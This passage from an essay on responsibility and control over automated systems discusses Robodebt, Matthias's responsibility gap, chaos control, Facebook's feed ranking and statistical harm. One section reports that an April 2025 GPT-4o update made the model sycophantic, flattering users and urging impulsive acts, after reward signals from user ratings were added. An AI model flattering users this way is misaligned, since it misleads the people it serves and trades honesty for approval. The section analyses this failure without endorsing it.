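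Being answerable means owing an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. She may justify what happened by showing that it was not wrong, or she may admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse, such as ignorance she could not reasonably have avoided. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The explanation can be demanded by the people whose interests she had to protect, here the colleague who wrote the draft.

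David Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, would disagree. On his view, a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what she did, and nobody can respond to a harm she could not foresee. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper. Kiener distinguishes the opportunity to avoid a harm as it happens from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The research leader had the earlier opportunity each time she revised her instructions. Her answerability is "strict" in roughly the way some criminal offences are, because it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

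This also improves on Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to Vargas, because it gives a less arbitrary way to decide how coarsely to describe the outcome. A person's role determines which types of harm she must guard against. A research leader must guard against leaks of confidential work, even if she could not have imagined this particular leak.

But strict answerability is a duty that comes with a role, and it is weak evidence of control. The research leader owes her colleague an explanation even though she had no control over the leak. More than one party can owe a full explanation. If the software failed to carry out reasonable instructions, its provider must answer too. Baum and colleagues warn that written instructions and inspection records can become a show of control that changes nothing in practice. They also leave aside cases where an institution is in charge rather than a person, as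 with most feeds and benefit systems.

### Robodebt

The discussion so far has been about operators who understand too little. By contrast, the operators of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, could have explained its whole calculation in a few lines.

The Robodebt scheme was used to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how it began and why it continued, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the pay each person had declared with the pay employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the system asked the person for an explanation online. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, or none came, the system spread the reported pay evenly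 over the fortnights in the period, often a whole year, and calculated a debt. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

In an invented example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. While on the benefit, she truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer has reported A$26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

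If she had logged on and truthfully confirmed that she earned A$26,000 that year, the system would have used her answer to raise the debt, and it gave no warning of this.

Officials could know all three things about this system. The computation was a division. The failure was obvious to anyone who thought about irregular work. In November 2014 an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, wrote that the method was "flawed" because the law assessed income fortnightly, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Officials could also have foreseen the tendency, because only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so averaging would probably apply to most of the rest. By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

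The warnings continued for five years, as the Royal Commission describes:

| When | What officials learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups reported wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and Social Services obtained advice that averaging was allowed "as a last resort" |
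| August 2018 | Outside solicitors said in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said that averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who had gone to court | Human Services set out to recalculate her debt as nil, and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said that averaged pay could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | On 19 November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

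The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

One explanation is that the people who understood the scheme were not the people who could stop it. The official who wrote the 2014 email saw the fault clearly but had no power over another department's project. The explanation may fit the minister too. In February 2015 Human Services told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, that the plan would need a change in the law, but the later proposal to Cabinet said otherwise. The Royal Commission criticised his part in this. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found he had not engaged in corrupt conduct, and attributed his failure to realise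 that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed this as a rejection of key findings against him.

But the split between knowledge and authority can't explain the whole five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with how it ran, then resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April. The department could therefore stop the system. By March 2019 it also had the government lawyers' advice, and it responded by trying to end one woman's case. When tribunals ruled against averaging, it likewise corrected the individual debts and carried on with the rest. The department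 behaved much like the invented agency that repaired small faults promptly and froze when a fault affected 50,000 people.

At that stage the department had both understanding and authority, so it controlled the scheme, but it still used that control badly. The official in 2014 had understanding but lacked the authority needed for control.

Robodebt also seems to have met the tracing condition. Some officials understood what averaging did, and its omission from the Cabinet proposal suggests that somebody expected objections. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while that proposal was being prepared. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hope that tracing will ensure that there are people both able and motivated to prevent harm. Robodebt had officials who were able to prevent it,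 but they were motivated to achieve the savings.

Answerability also failed, because a duty to give an account protects people only if somebody can check whether the account is true. In 2017 Social Services at first gave the Ombudsman only its new legal advice, which supported averaging. When he pressed for any earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion. They explained the inconsistency by saying that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the data, but the plan had always allowed that. The Ombudsman still reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because the admissible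 evidence was insufficient to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The debt notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt, so recipients could not check it. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rule would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because anyone who has worked irregular shifts can see that dividing annual income by 26 does not show what a person earned each fortnight. Publishing a learned ranker's code and weights would reveal much less, and an auditor would have to run the system to find out what it does.

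## Control without prediction

Anyone with a claimant's pay records could have worked out in advance what debt Robodebt would calculate, but nobody can work out in advance what a machine will do if it keeps learning while it runs. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the operators of such a machine therefore lack control over it, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

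### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it.
2. She has control over it only if she can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave.
4. So nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does.

Matthias calls the resulting cases a responsibility gap. We could avoid it by giving up learning machines, but he thinks this is unrealistic because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as exploring planets or controlling traffic.

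The second premise comes from his account of operating manuals. A manual lists what a device will do in normal use, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine, since its behaviour depends partly on the inputs it receives after it leaves the factory.

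One of Matthias's examples is a group of elevators in a tall office building. The software learns from the building's traffic how to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting time will eventually reach its minimum, but the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular wait. The wait doesn't show that the engineers did bad work, because software that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

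Matthias cites Fischer and Ravizza for the first premise, but the control he describes includes a choice among available alternatives. This is closer to regulative control than to guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires.

### Who answers for the elevator

A common reply is that the people who decide to use an unpredictable machine are responsible for the results. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that learns are responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that its behaviour would be unpredictable. Its designers and manufacturers may share the responsibility. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon has some control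 over whether it kills anyone, even if she can't predict whom it will kill.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that the elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but separates this from responsibility for the executive's wait. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. If the manufacturer gave fair warning and the building's owner had good reasons to accept the risk, it does seem unjust to blame either of them.

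Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would say that this still leaves no gap. In their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. If nobody is to blame, the executive was simply unlucky, as he would have been in a traffic jam. Matthias himself thinks nobody is responsible if a technician steering a Mars rover from Earth loses it in a sandstorm. It is harder to accept that a death was nobody's fault, although the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend would at least entitle the victim's family to an explanation.

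*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage" for a different reason. It argues that AI systems can't bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. This doesn't follow, because it's possible that nobody is responsible. A sandstorm can't bear responsibility either, but that doesn't make the technician responsible for losing the rover.

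*The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no solution to the moral problem is accepted widely enough to settle it. But an operator's control depends mainly on the second premise, which can be tested without first deciding who is to blame.

### Three things to predict

"Predicting a machine's behaviour" could mean predicting any of these:

- **A single output:** whether the elevators will strand this executive on Tuesday.
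- **The distribution of outputs:** how many waits in 10,000 will last more than ten minutes.
- **The direction of a small change:** whether a heavier penalty for long waits will make them rarer.

Matthias means predicting a single output. In a footnote he considers statistical predictions, such as that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, and dismisses them because they don't guarantee against errors. He is right that they don't, but control doesn't require a guarantee. A driver controls her car even though she can't guarantee that a tyre won't burst.

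Suppose the building's manager wants no more than 1 wait in 10,000 to exceed ten minutes, and last month's figure was 6 in 10,000. She raises the software's penalty for long waits, and the figure falls to 3. She raises it again, and the figure falls to 1. To do this, she needs to know that a heavier penalty will make long waits rarer, and she needs a way to check that it has. She doesn't predict any individual wait, and she can't say beforehand how much each increase will achieve.

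She could also have protected the executive without predicting his wait, by adding a fixed rule that sends the next free elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the software has learned. People can often avert things they can't predict, although Matthias says that the manufacturer could not have "predicted or averted" the outcome.

To steer a system, an operator mainly needs to know which way a change will move it. This is easier to know for results that the setting affects directly. In the invented feed, an engineer who cuts the comment weight knows that the photograph will gain on the election post, but she has to test whether users will quarrel less.

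The distribution matters most when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The operator then has to decide in advance whether the risk is acceptable, even though she can't tell from the risk which case will go wrong.

### Holding a chaotic system still

Chaotic systems are a harder test of the second premise, because tiny errors in measuring them soon ruin any forecast. A standard example is the logistic map:

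x(next) = r × x × (1 − x)

Let x be the size of an insect population this year, as a fraction of the largest possible population, and let r set how fast it grows. When r is 3.9, the population usually jumps around between about 0.10 and 0.98 and never settles. It would stay the same from year to year at one value in that range, x* = 1 − 1/3.9 ≈ 0.744, but this value is unstable. Near x*, each year multiplies the deviation by about −1.9, so a population slightly above x* this year will be almost twice as far below it next year. Measuring the population a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast near x* by only about 11 years, because 1.9¹¹ is more than 1,000.

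Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system near an unstable value like this by making small, repeated changes to one setting. Here the setting is r. If the population is a distance d above x*, two effects need to cancel:

- The deviation moves the next value by about −1.9 × d.
- Changing r by Δr moves the next value by about x* × (1 − x*) × Δr, or 0.19066 × Δr.

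They cancel when Δr = (1.9 / 0.19066) × d, which is about 9.97 × d.

For example, if x is 0.7486, it is about 0.005 too high, so the operator raises r by about 0.05 for one year. She then measures the population again and works out a new correction.

| Year | Population with r fixed at 3.9 | Population with r corrected every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7486 | 0.7486 |
| 1 | 0.7340 | 0.7434 |
| 2 | 0.7615 | 0.7436 |
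| 3 | 0.7083 | 0.7436 |
| 5 | 0.6104 | 0.7436 |
| 7 | 0.2622 | 0.7436 |

The corrections let her predict that the population will be close to 0.744 in 50 years, when otherwise she couldn't say where it would be. Matthias treats prediction as a requirement for control, but here she can predict the population *because* she controls it.

The operator doesn't need to know the equation either. Ott and colleagues explain how to use past measurements to estimate the unstable states, how deviations grow and how the setting affects the system. Experimenters soon used the method on a physical system without having equations for it, and switched the system between two patterns at will. Chaos can be an advantage because a chaotic system passes close to many unstable patterns, and small corrections can hold it to whichever one the operator prefers. Small changes to a stable system only slightly alter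 what it already does.

The operator can't use this method until the system happens to come near the target, and the smaller the corrections she can make, the longer she waits on average. If a random disturbance knocks the system away, she has to wait again. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses the same formula at r = 3.9 and lets r change by at most 0.08, so the corrections work only when x is within about 0.008 of x*. The researchers used the formula to drive a larger system. They switched the corrections on at step 50 and off at step 400, and chaos returned about 50 steps later.

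The second premise is therefore false if it means that control requires long-range prediction. The operator still needs to predict one step ahead, measure the system accurately and promptly, and know how her setting affects it. This doesn't show that people can control every AI system this way, since a language model has billions of learned numbers and its operators may not agree on what to measure.

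### When correction comes too late

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They describe a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and list ways in which each part can fail. Four situations are especially serious for an operator who relies on correcting mistakes after they happen:

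- The harm is delayed. A feed may take a year to sour a user's view of her neighbours, and by then the engineers may have changed the ranker so often that they can't tell which change was responsible.
- Nobody measures the harm. If a benefits agency counts the money it recovers but not the people it wrongly bills, a faulty system may look like a success.
- The harm is irreversible. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The parents can switch the robot off, but they can't undo the injury.
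- The system changes faster than anyone checks it.

The method can control the chaotic population only if measurements are recent enough. *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* (Claussen, 2002) shows that when measurements are τ steps old, the method fails if deviations grow by a factor of 1 + 1/τ or more per step. Deviations in the population grow by a factor of 1.9 each year. The limit is 2 for measurements that are one year old, so control is still possible, but it falls to 1.5 for measurements that are two years old, and the method fails.

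Even a delay of one year makes control much harder. By Claussen's equations, the operator must change r by between about 4.7 and 5.2 times last year's deviation, in the opposite direction, because the population has since moved to the other side of x*. The best correction in this range shrinks small deviations by only about 5% a year in the long run, whereas a single correction based on a current measurement removes almost the whole deviation.

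An operator can partly make up for slow measurement by predicting further ahead. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) do this for systems that move too fast to measure and correct within one cycle, calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due. So an operator who checks a system daily can manage with much poorer forecasts than one who checks it once a year. When the harm is irreversible, though, frequent checks help only if they catch the problem before the harm occurs.

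### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually detailed about what went wrong, although it is the company's own account.

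OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour much as the weights in a feed ranker shape the feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

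The tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI followed the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

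The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the restoration was complete after about five.

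OpenAI needed to know how often the model was sycophantic, which it hadn't measured. It didn't need to predict what the model would say to a particular user, and couldn't have. It could have suspected that the model would become more sycophantic, since it acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. The combined effect of several changes was harder to foresee, because changes that each look harmless can do harm together. But a sycophancy test on the finished model might well have revealed the problem, and OpenAI has since said that it is adding such tests.

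The trial with users may have been worse than uninformative, because people often like being flattered. In the population example, an operator who lowers r when she should raise it makes deviations grow by a factor of 3.8 a year instead of 1.9. Similarly, a company that adjusted its model only by users' approval could make it more flattering with every update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own specification for its models, which has a section against sycophancy. The company had the right goal, but by relying on users' approval to measure progress, it could move further from that goal.

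OpenAI's response to the testers' warning is easy to judge too harshly. Expert testers may often feel that a model is slightly off without anything bad coming of it, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. But it could have asked the testers what was bothering them, or run a longer trial. It has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such impressions even when test results look good, and says it will sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

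The rollback shows that OpenAI had good control over which model people used, but much less over the effects the new model had already had. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the later account acknowledges that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old model could not undo anything they had done on the new one's advice. Some harm may also have been delayed. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

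OpenAI had a warning, could have delayed the launch and could have tested for the problem. Its inability to predict individual responses is therefore a poor excuse, and there was no responsibility gap.

### How much control is enough

Miller argues that unpredictability reduces control by degrees and doesn't necessarily eliminate it, so the question is whether the remaining control is acceptable. For an autonomous weapon, he thinks this depends on things like how much damage it can do, how far it can travel and whether civilians are nearby. It also matters whether the weapon keeps learning during a mission. Preventing it from learning makes its behaviour more predictable, whereas a smaller warhead or a shorter range only limits the harm from its mistakes.

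*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* also treats control as a matter of degree. The chapter replies to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who worries that machine learning pushes scientists out of the loop because they can't interpret what the models have learned. It accepts much of what he says about opacity but argues that he neglects other important parts of these systems, over which scientists can keep meaningful control.

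If control comes in degrees, we need a standard for how much is enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use the term "control gap" for the difference between the causal control an agent has and the control it morally ought to have. The same unpredictability might be harmless in software that recommends songs and unacceptable in a weapon. Framing the problem as a control gap seems better than asking whether anybody can predict the machine, but it leaves the difficult question of how much risk is acceptable in each case.

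DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) also argues that the ethical problem is that a system's behaviour may not be predictable enough, rather than a lack of responsibility. It points out that human decisions in war have always been opaque, and that an AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Such records could make it easier to hold a commander to account and to correct the system before its next mission. But they can't help anyone the weapon has already killed, so the commander needs a good estimate of the risk of such deaths before deploying it.

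## Averages and individual outcomes: control depends on the description

The manager in the elevator example made very long waits rarer just by raising a penalty in the software, without foreseeing any individual wait. She controlled how many people waited more than ten minutes, but not whether one particular executive did. Whether she controlled the outcome therefore seems to depend on how we describe it.

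### One act under several descriptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes an example from Donald Davidson. Someone flips a switch, which turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a burglar. Davidson holds that she performs one act, which we can describe in four ways. She flips the switch and lights the room intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally.

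In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) describes a man who pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. In one act, he moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the household. We can find out what he is doing intentionally by asking him "Why?" He might answer that he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the tank. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, notes that these answers reverse the order of his reasoning, which starts from what he wants and works back to the means.

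An engineer who cuts the comment weight can explain why she is doing it. She is typing a 1 to lower the weight, and lowering the weight to show people fewer quarrels. But if a user asks why she put his cousin's photograph at the top of his feed that morning, she will say she didn't know she had.

Control is different from intention, though. In one version of the pump case, the man knows the water is poisoned and keeps pumping because he wants his pay. Anscombe concludes that he does not poison the household intentionally. But he can stop whenever he likes, and he knows what will happen if he doesn't, so he controls whether he poisons them.

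A workable test is that someone controls an outcome under a description if she can deliberately make that description true or false, and can tell whether she has succeeded. The woman at the switch fails this test for "alerting the burglar" only because she doesn't know he is there. If someone tells her, she can leave the light off. The engineer's problem is harder to fix. Even if she learns what one user saw this morning, she can't use the comment weight to decide what he sees tomorrow, because the same weight applies to everybody and his feed also depends on many other things. (She may be able to pin a post to his feed, but that is a different act.)

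Acting on a feed indirectly doesn't by itself rule out controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. She moves the left arm only indirectly, but she can still put it where she wants.

### Five hundred extra engagements

Suppose a platform tests a new comment weight on a random half of its users and records one million impressions (showings of a post to a user) in each group. The old weight yields 10,000 engagements (1.00%) and the new one 10,500 (1.05%).

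The two counts would differ a little even if the new weight did nothing. If the impressions are independent of one another, the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is:

√(1,000,000 × 0.0100 × 0.9900 + 1,000,000 × 0.0105 × 0.9895) ≈ 142

The observed difference of 500 is about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about once in 2,200 tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 220 to 780 extra engagements. If the true effect is 500, a second test of the same size would find a statistically significant rise about 94% of the time. The engineer can therefore produce the rise repeatedly and detect it.

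Her ability to detect it depends on the size of the test:

| Impressions in each group | Engagements, old and new weight | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 and 105 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 and 1,050 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 and 10,500 | 3.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 and 105,000 | 11.1 |

A small forum could adopt the same weight and get the same rise in its engagement rate. That rate would depend on the weight just as much as the large platform's does, but the forum's staff could never tell what effect their adjustments had.

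These figures somewhat overstate the test's precision, because real impressions are not independent. Each user sees many posts, and some people engage far more than others. If each user accounts for 20 impressions, with a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the standard error grows by about 40% and the rise is only 2.5 standard errors. The platform would need roughly twice as many users to restore the original precision.

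A larger test still wouldn't show *which* engagements the new weight caused, because each user saw the feed under only one of the weights. If the new weight only added engagements, it caused about 500 of the 10,500, or 1 in 21. But it may also have put some people off. If it caused 3,500 engagements and prevented 3,000 others, the totals would be the same. The engineer knows the net effect fairly well, but not how many people's behaviour she changed, or whose.

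### Individuals and crowds

Recommenders predict individuals poorly. Narayanan reported in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The software selected these posts for their high predicted engagement, yet users usually didn't respond to them. Narayanan attributes this to people, who "are just not that predictable", rather than to bad algorithms.

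The software's probabilities can be right even when the engagement rate is low. If it correctly gives each of 100 posts a 1% chance, a user should engage with one post on average, but there is a 37% chance that she will engage with none. Over a million impressions, the expected total is 10,000, and the actual total typically differs from that by only about 100, or 1%. Narayanan thinks that recommenders are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in aggregate. They can find posts that will appeal to many people, and can match niche posts to the few who are receptive to them.

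In another of Anscombe's examples, a shopper fills her basket from a list while a detective follows her and lists what she takes. Thompson explains that if the list and basket don't match, the shopper corrects the basket, but the detective corrects his list. A platform's engineers are like the shopper when they deal with rates. If there are more quarrels than they want, they change the feed. With individuals, they are more like the detective. If the model gives a user an 8% chance of commenting and he usually stays silent, retraining lowers the estimate but doesn't change his behavior.

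The success of individual posts is just as hard to foresee. Narayanan cites a 2016 study that tried to predict how often people would retweet a given tweet. The best model explained no more than half the variation, and was barely more accurate than one that ignored the tweet's content. But the overall pattern is very regular. According to a 2022 paper he cites, the top 20% of an account's TikTok videos get 76% of its views, and its most popular video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one. TikTok can count on a few huge successes without knowing which videos they will be.

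An operator can also control an average that doesn't reliably reflect what she cares about. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so an engineer who could reliably raise "engagement this week" might also have been lowering "engagement this year". Advertising has a cruder version of the problem. If 0.1% of people click on a picture of toenail fungus, the advertising software records a success because so few people click on any advert, but it doesn't record how many of the others were disgusted.

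### The demotions that did not demote

In the engagement test, the engineer could steer the total but not the individual results. Facebook had the opposite problem in 2019, when it could change an individual post's score exactly as intended but still not get the result it wanted. Merrill and Oremus described the episode in the same Washington Post article that revealed the weight of the angry reaction.

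The average post in Facebook's ranking scored a few hundred. If its software classified a post as probably harmful, Facebook could demote it by halving its score. In 2019 one of the company's data scientists discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed, and one employee wrote that it was a "scary thought" that demotions of civic posts were not working.

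Suppose the other posts in a feed score between 200 and 400. If Facebook halves the score of a flagged post, a post with a score of 390 drops to 195 and goes to the bottom, but one with a score of a billion drops to 500 million and stays first. Facebook would have had to halve that score 22 times to get it below 300. Users see only the order of the posts, and halving changes the order only if a lower-ranked post has more than half the flagged post's original score.

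So Facebook could halve the score of every post it flagged without moving down the posts that mattered most. An average could hide this. In an invented example, Facebook demotes 1,000 posts, and 999 of them get 20 views each instead of 100. The last has such a high score that it stays at the top and still gets a million views. The demotion worked for 99.9% of the posts, but total views fell by only 7%. Merrill and Oremus report that "a few" posts scored this high but not how many people saw them, so the actual damage is unclear.

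A demotion rule that specifies the result, such as "put this post below the first fifty", would not have this weakness. A cap also helps because, unlike a percentage cut, it limits the worst case. Right after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the weight it gave live videos at 60. That weight could previously go as high as 600 and had helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

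### Does setting a rate mean controlling the harms?

In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained models to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". Narayanan reports that the first successful model reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company launched a weaker version. It accepted more objectionable content than the first model would have allowed. One might say that the company controlled the harm those extra posts did, or only the risk of harm.

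Suppose a platform has a million teenage users, 2,000 of whom see a post encouraging self-harm in a typical month. The engineers test a change to the ranker that makes teenagers stay longer but raises the monthly number to 3,000. An executive sees both results and approves the change. Nobody can predict which teenagers will be the extra thousand. After the launch, a girl called Maya is among the 3,000.

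On one view, the executive controlled only Maya's risk of seeing such a post, raising it from 0.2% to 0.3%. Whether Maya saw one depended on what she had lingered on, what strangers had posted and when she opened the app. Maya might have seen it under the old ranker too.

On the other view, the executive controlled the harms themselves. A rate is just the cases that make it up, so someone who knowingly causes a thousand more exposures exposes a thousand actual teenagers.

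The second view is right about the thousand, but it doesn't follow that the executive controlled what happened to Maya. A lottery organiser decides that there will be ten winners without deciding that Alice will be one of them. Similarly, the executive decided that about a thousand more teenagers would see these posts without deciding that Maya would.

Someone who holds the first view makes the reverse mistake if they reason that, because each exposure was only a risk, the exposures together were only a risk. If the exposures are independent, chance typically moves the monthly total by only about 55 either side of 3,000, so a rise of about a thousand was practically certain. One viral post could make the total swing more widely in a given month, but the rise would still show over a longer period. Before the launch, "a small risk" was a fair description of what Maya faced, but not of what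 the executive was choosing.

The risk view gets weaker still when the victims belong to a group that the operator can identify. Suppose 10,000 of the teenagers have already lingered on posts about self-harm:

| Group | Exposed under the old ranker | Exposed under the new ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 who lingered on such posts | 500 (5%) | 1,400 (14%) |
| The other 990,000 | 1,500 (0.15%) | 1,600 (0.16%) |
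| All teenagers | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The figures are invented, but some concentration of this kind is likely, since recommenders are good at matching niche posts to receptive users. The executive could prevent about 900 of the extra 1,000 exposures by keeping the 10,000 on the old ranker, without ever learning which 900. "We couldn't have known who would be hurt" is true but a poor excuse, because she only needed to know which group they would come from.

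Saying that someone controls the number of people harmed doesn't settle whether she acted wrongly, so this conclusion doesn't by itself condemn the many ordinary decisions it may seem to. A transport minister who raises a speed limit may know that about twenty more people a year will die, and few would call her a killer. She may have good reasons, and because she controls the number of deaths, she can be asked for them. Likewise, the executive would have to explain why longer visits to an app were worth a thousand more exposures.

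### What Maya can claim

Holding the executive accountable for the total does not settle what the firm owes Maya. If everyone who would have seen such a post under the old ranker also saw one under the new ranker, the change caused 1,000 of the 3,000 exposures, so there is a one-in-three chance that it caused hers. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, Maya and the other 2,999 people would each lose, even though the firm caused about 1,000 of the exposures. If the change had instead raised the number from 2,000 to 5,000, the chance would be 60% and all 5,000 would win, including the 2,000 who would have seen the posts anyway.

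Many legal scholars think courts should not decide even the second case on statistics alone. In their standard example, a bus hits somebody in the dark, and the only evidence against a company is that it runs most of the buses in town. The philosopher Lewis Ross points out that such statistics can be more reliable than eyewitnesses, whom courts routinely believe. He argues that justice sometimes requires courts to decide civil cases on statistics alone, citing examples of pharmaceutical and industrial negligence.

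Maya's case is closer to his examples than to the bus. The bus company may have had nothing to do with the accident, whereas the platform certainly exposed about a thousand teenagers, and its executive knew beforehand that it would. A court could order the firm to pay each of the 3,000 a third of their damages. If their losses were similar, the firm would pay roughly the right total, but it would pay too little to the thousand whom the change exposed and too much to everybody else.

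## Measuring how finely an operator can steer

The executive in Maya's case could choose between two rankers, one that led to about 2,000 harmful exposures a month and one that led to about 3,000. If her engineers had built a setting that could hold the number anywhere between 500 and 5,000, she would have had much finer control over it.

The philosopher James Woodward calls this property of a cause its specificity. In 2010 he illustrated it with a radio. The on-off switch controls only whether a listener hears anything, while the tuning dial lets her pick the station. Woodward was writing about biology, where cells show a similar contrast. A cell needs both DNA and an enzyme called RNA polymerase to make RNA. Changing the DNA sequence changes which RNA the cell makes, whereas changing the enzyme mostly affects whether it makes any.

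Woodward also uses "specificity" for a second property, the degree to which a cause affects only one thing. We call this targeting. A radio's volume knob that also changes the station may offer many different volumes, but it is badly targeted.

### Bits of control

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, put a number on the first property:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

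C is the lever and E is the outcome. H is entropy, the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of eight. H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the lever's setting, and H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference, called mutual information, is how much knowing the setting reduces our uncertainty about the outcome.

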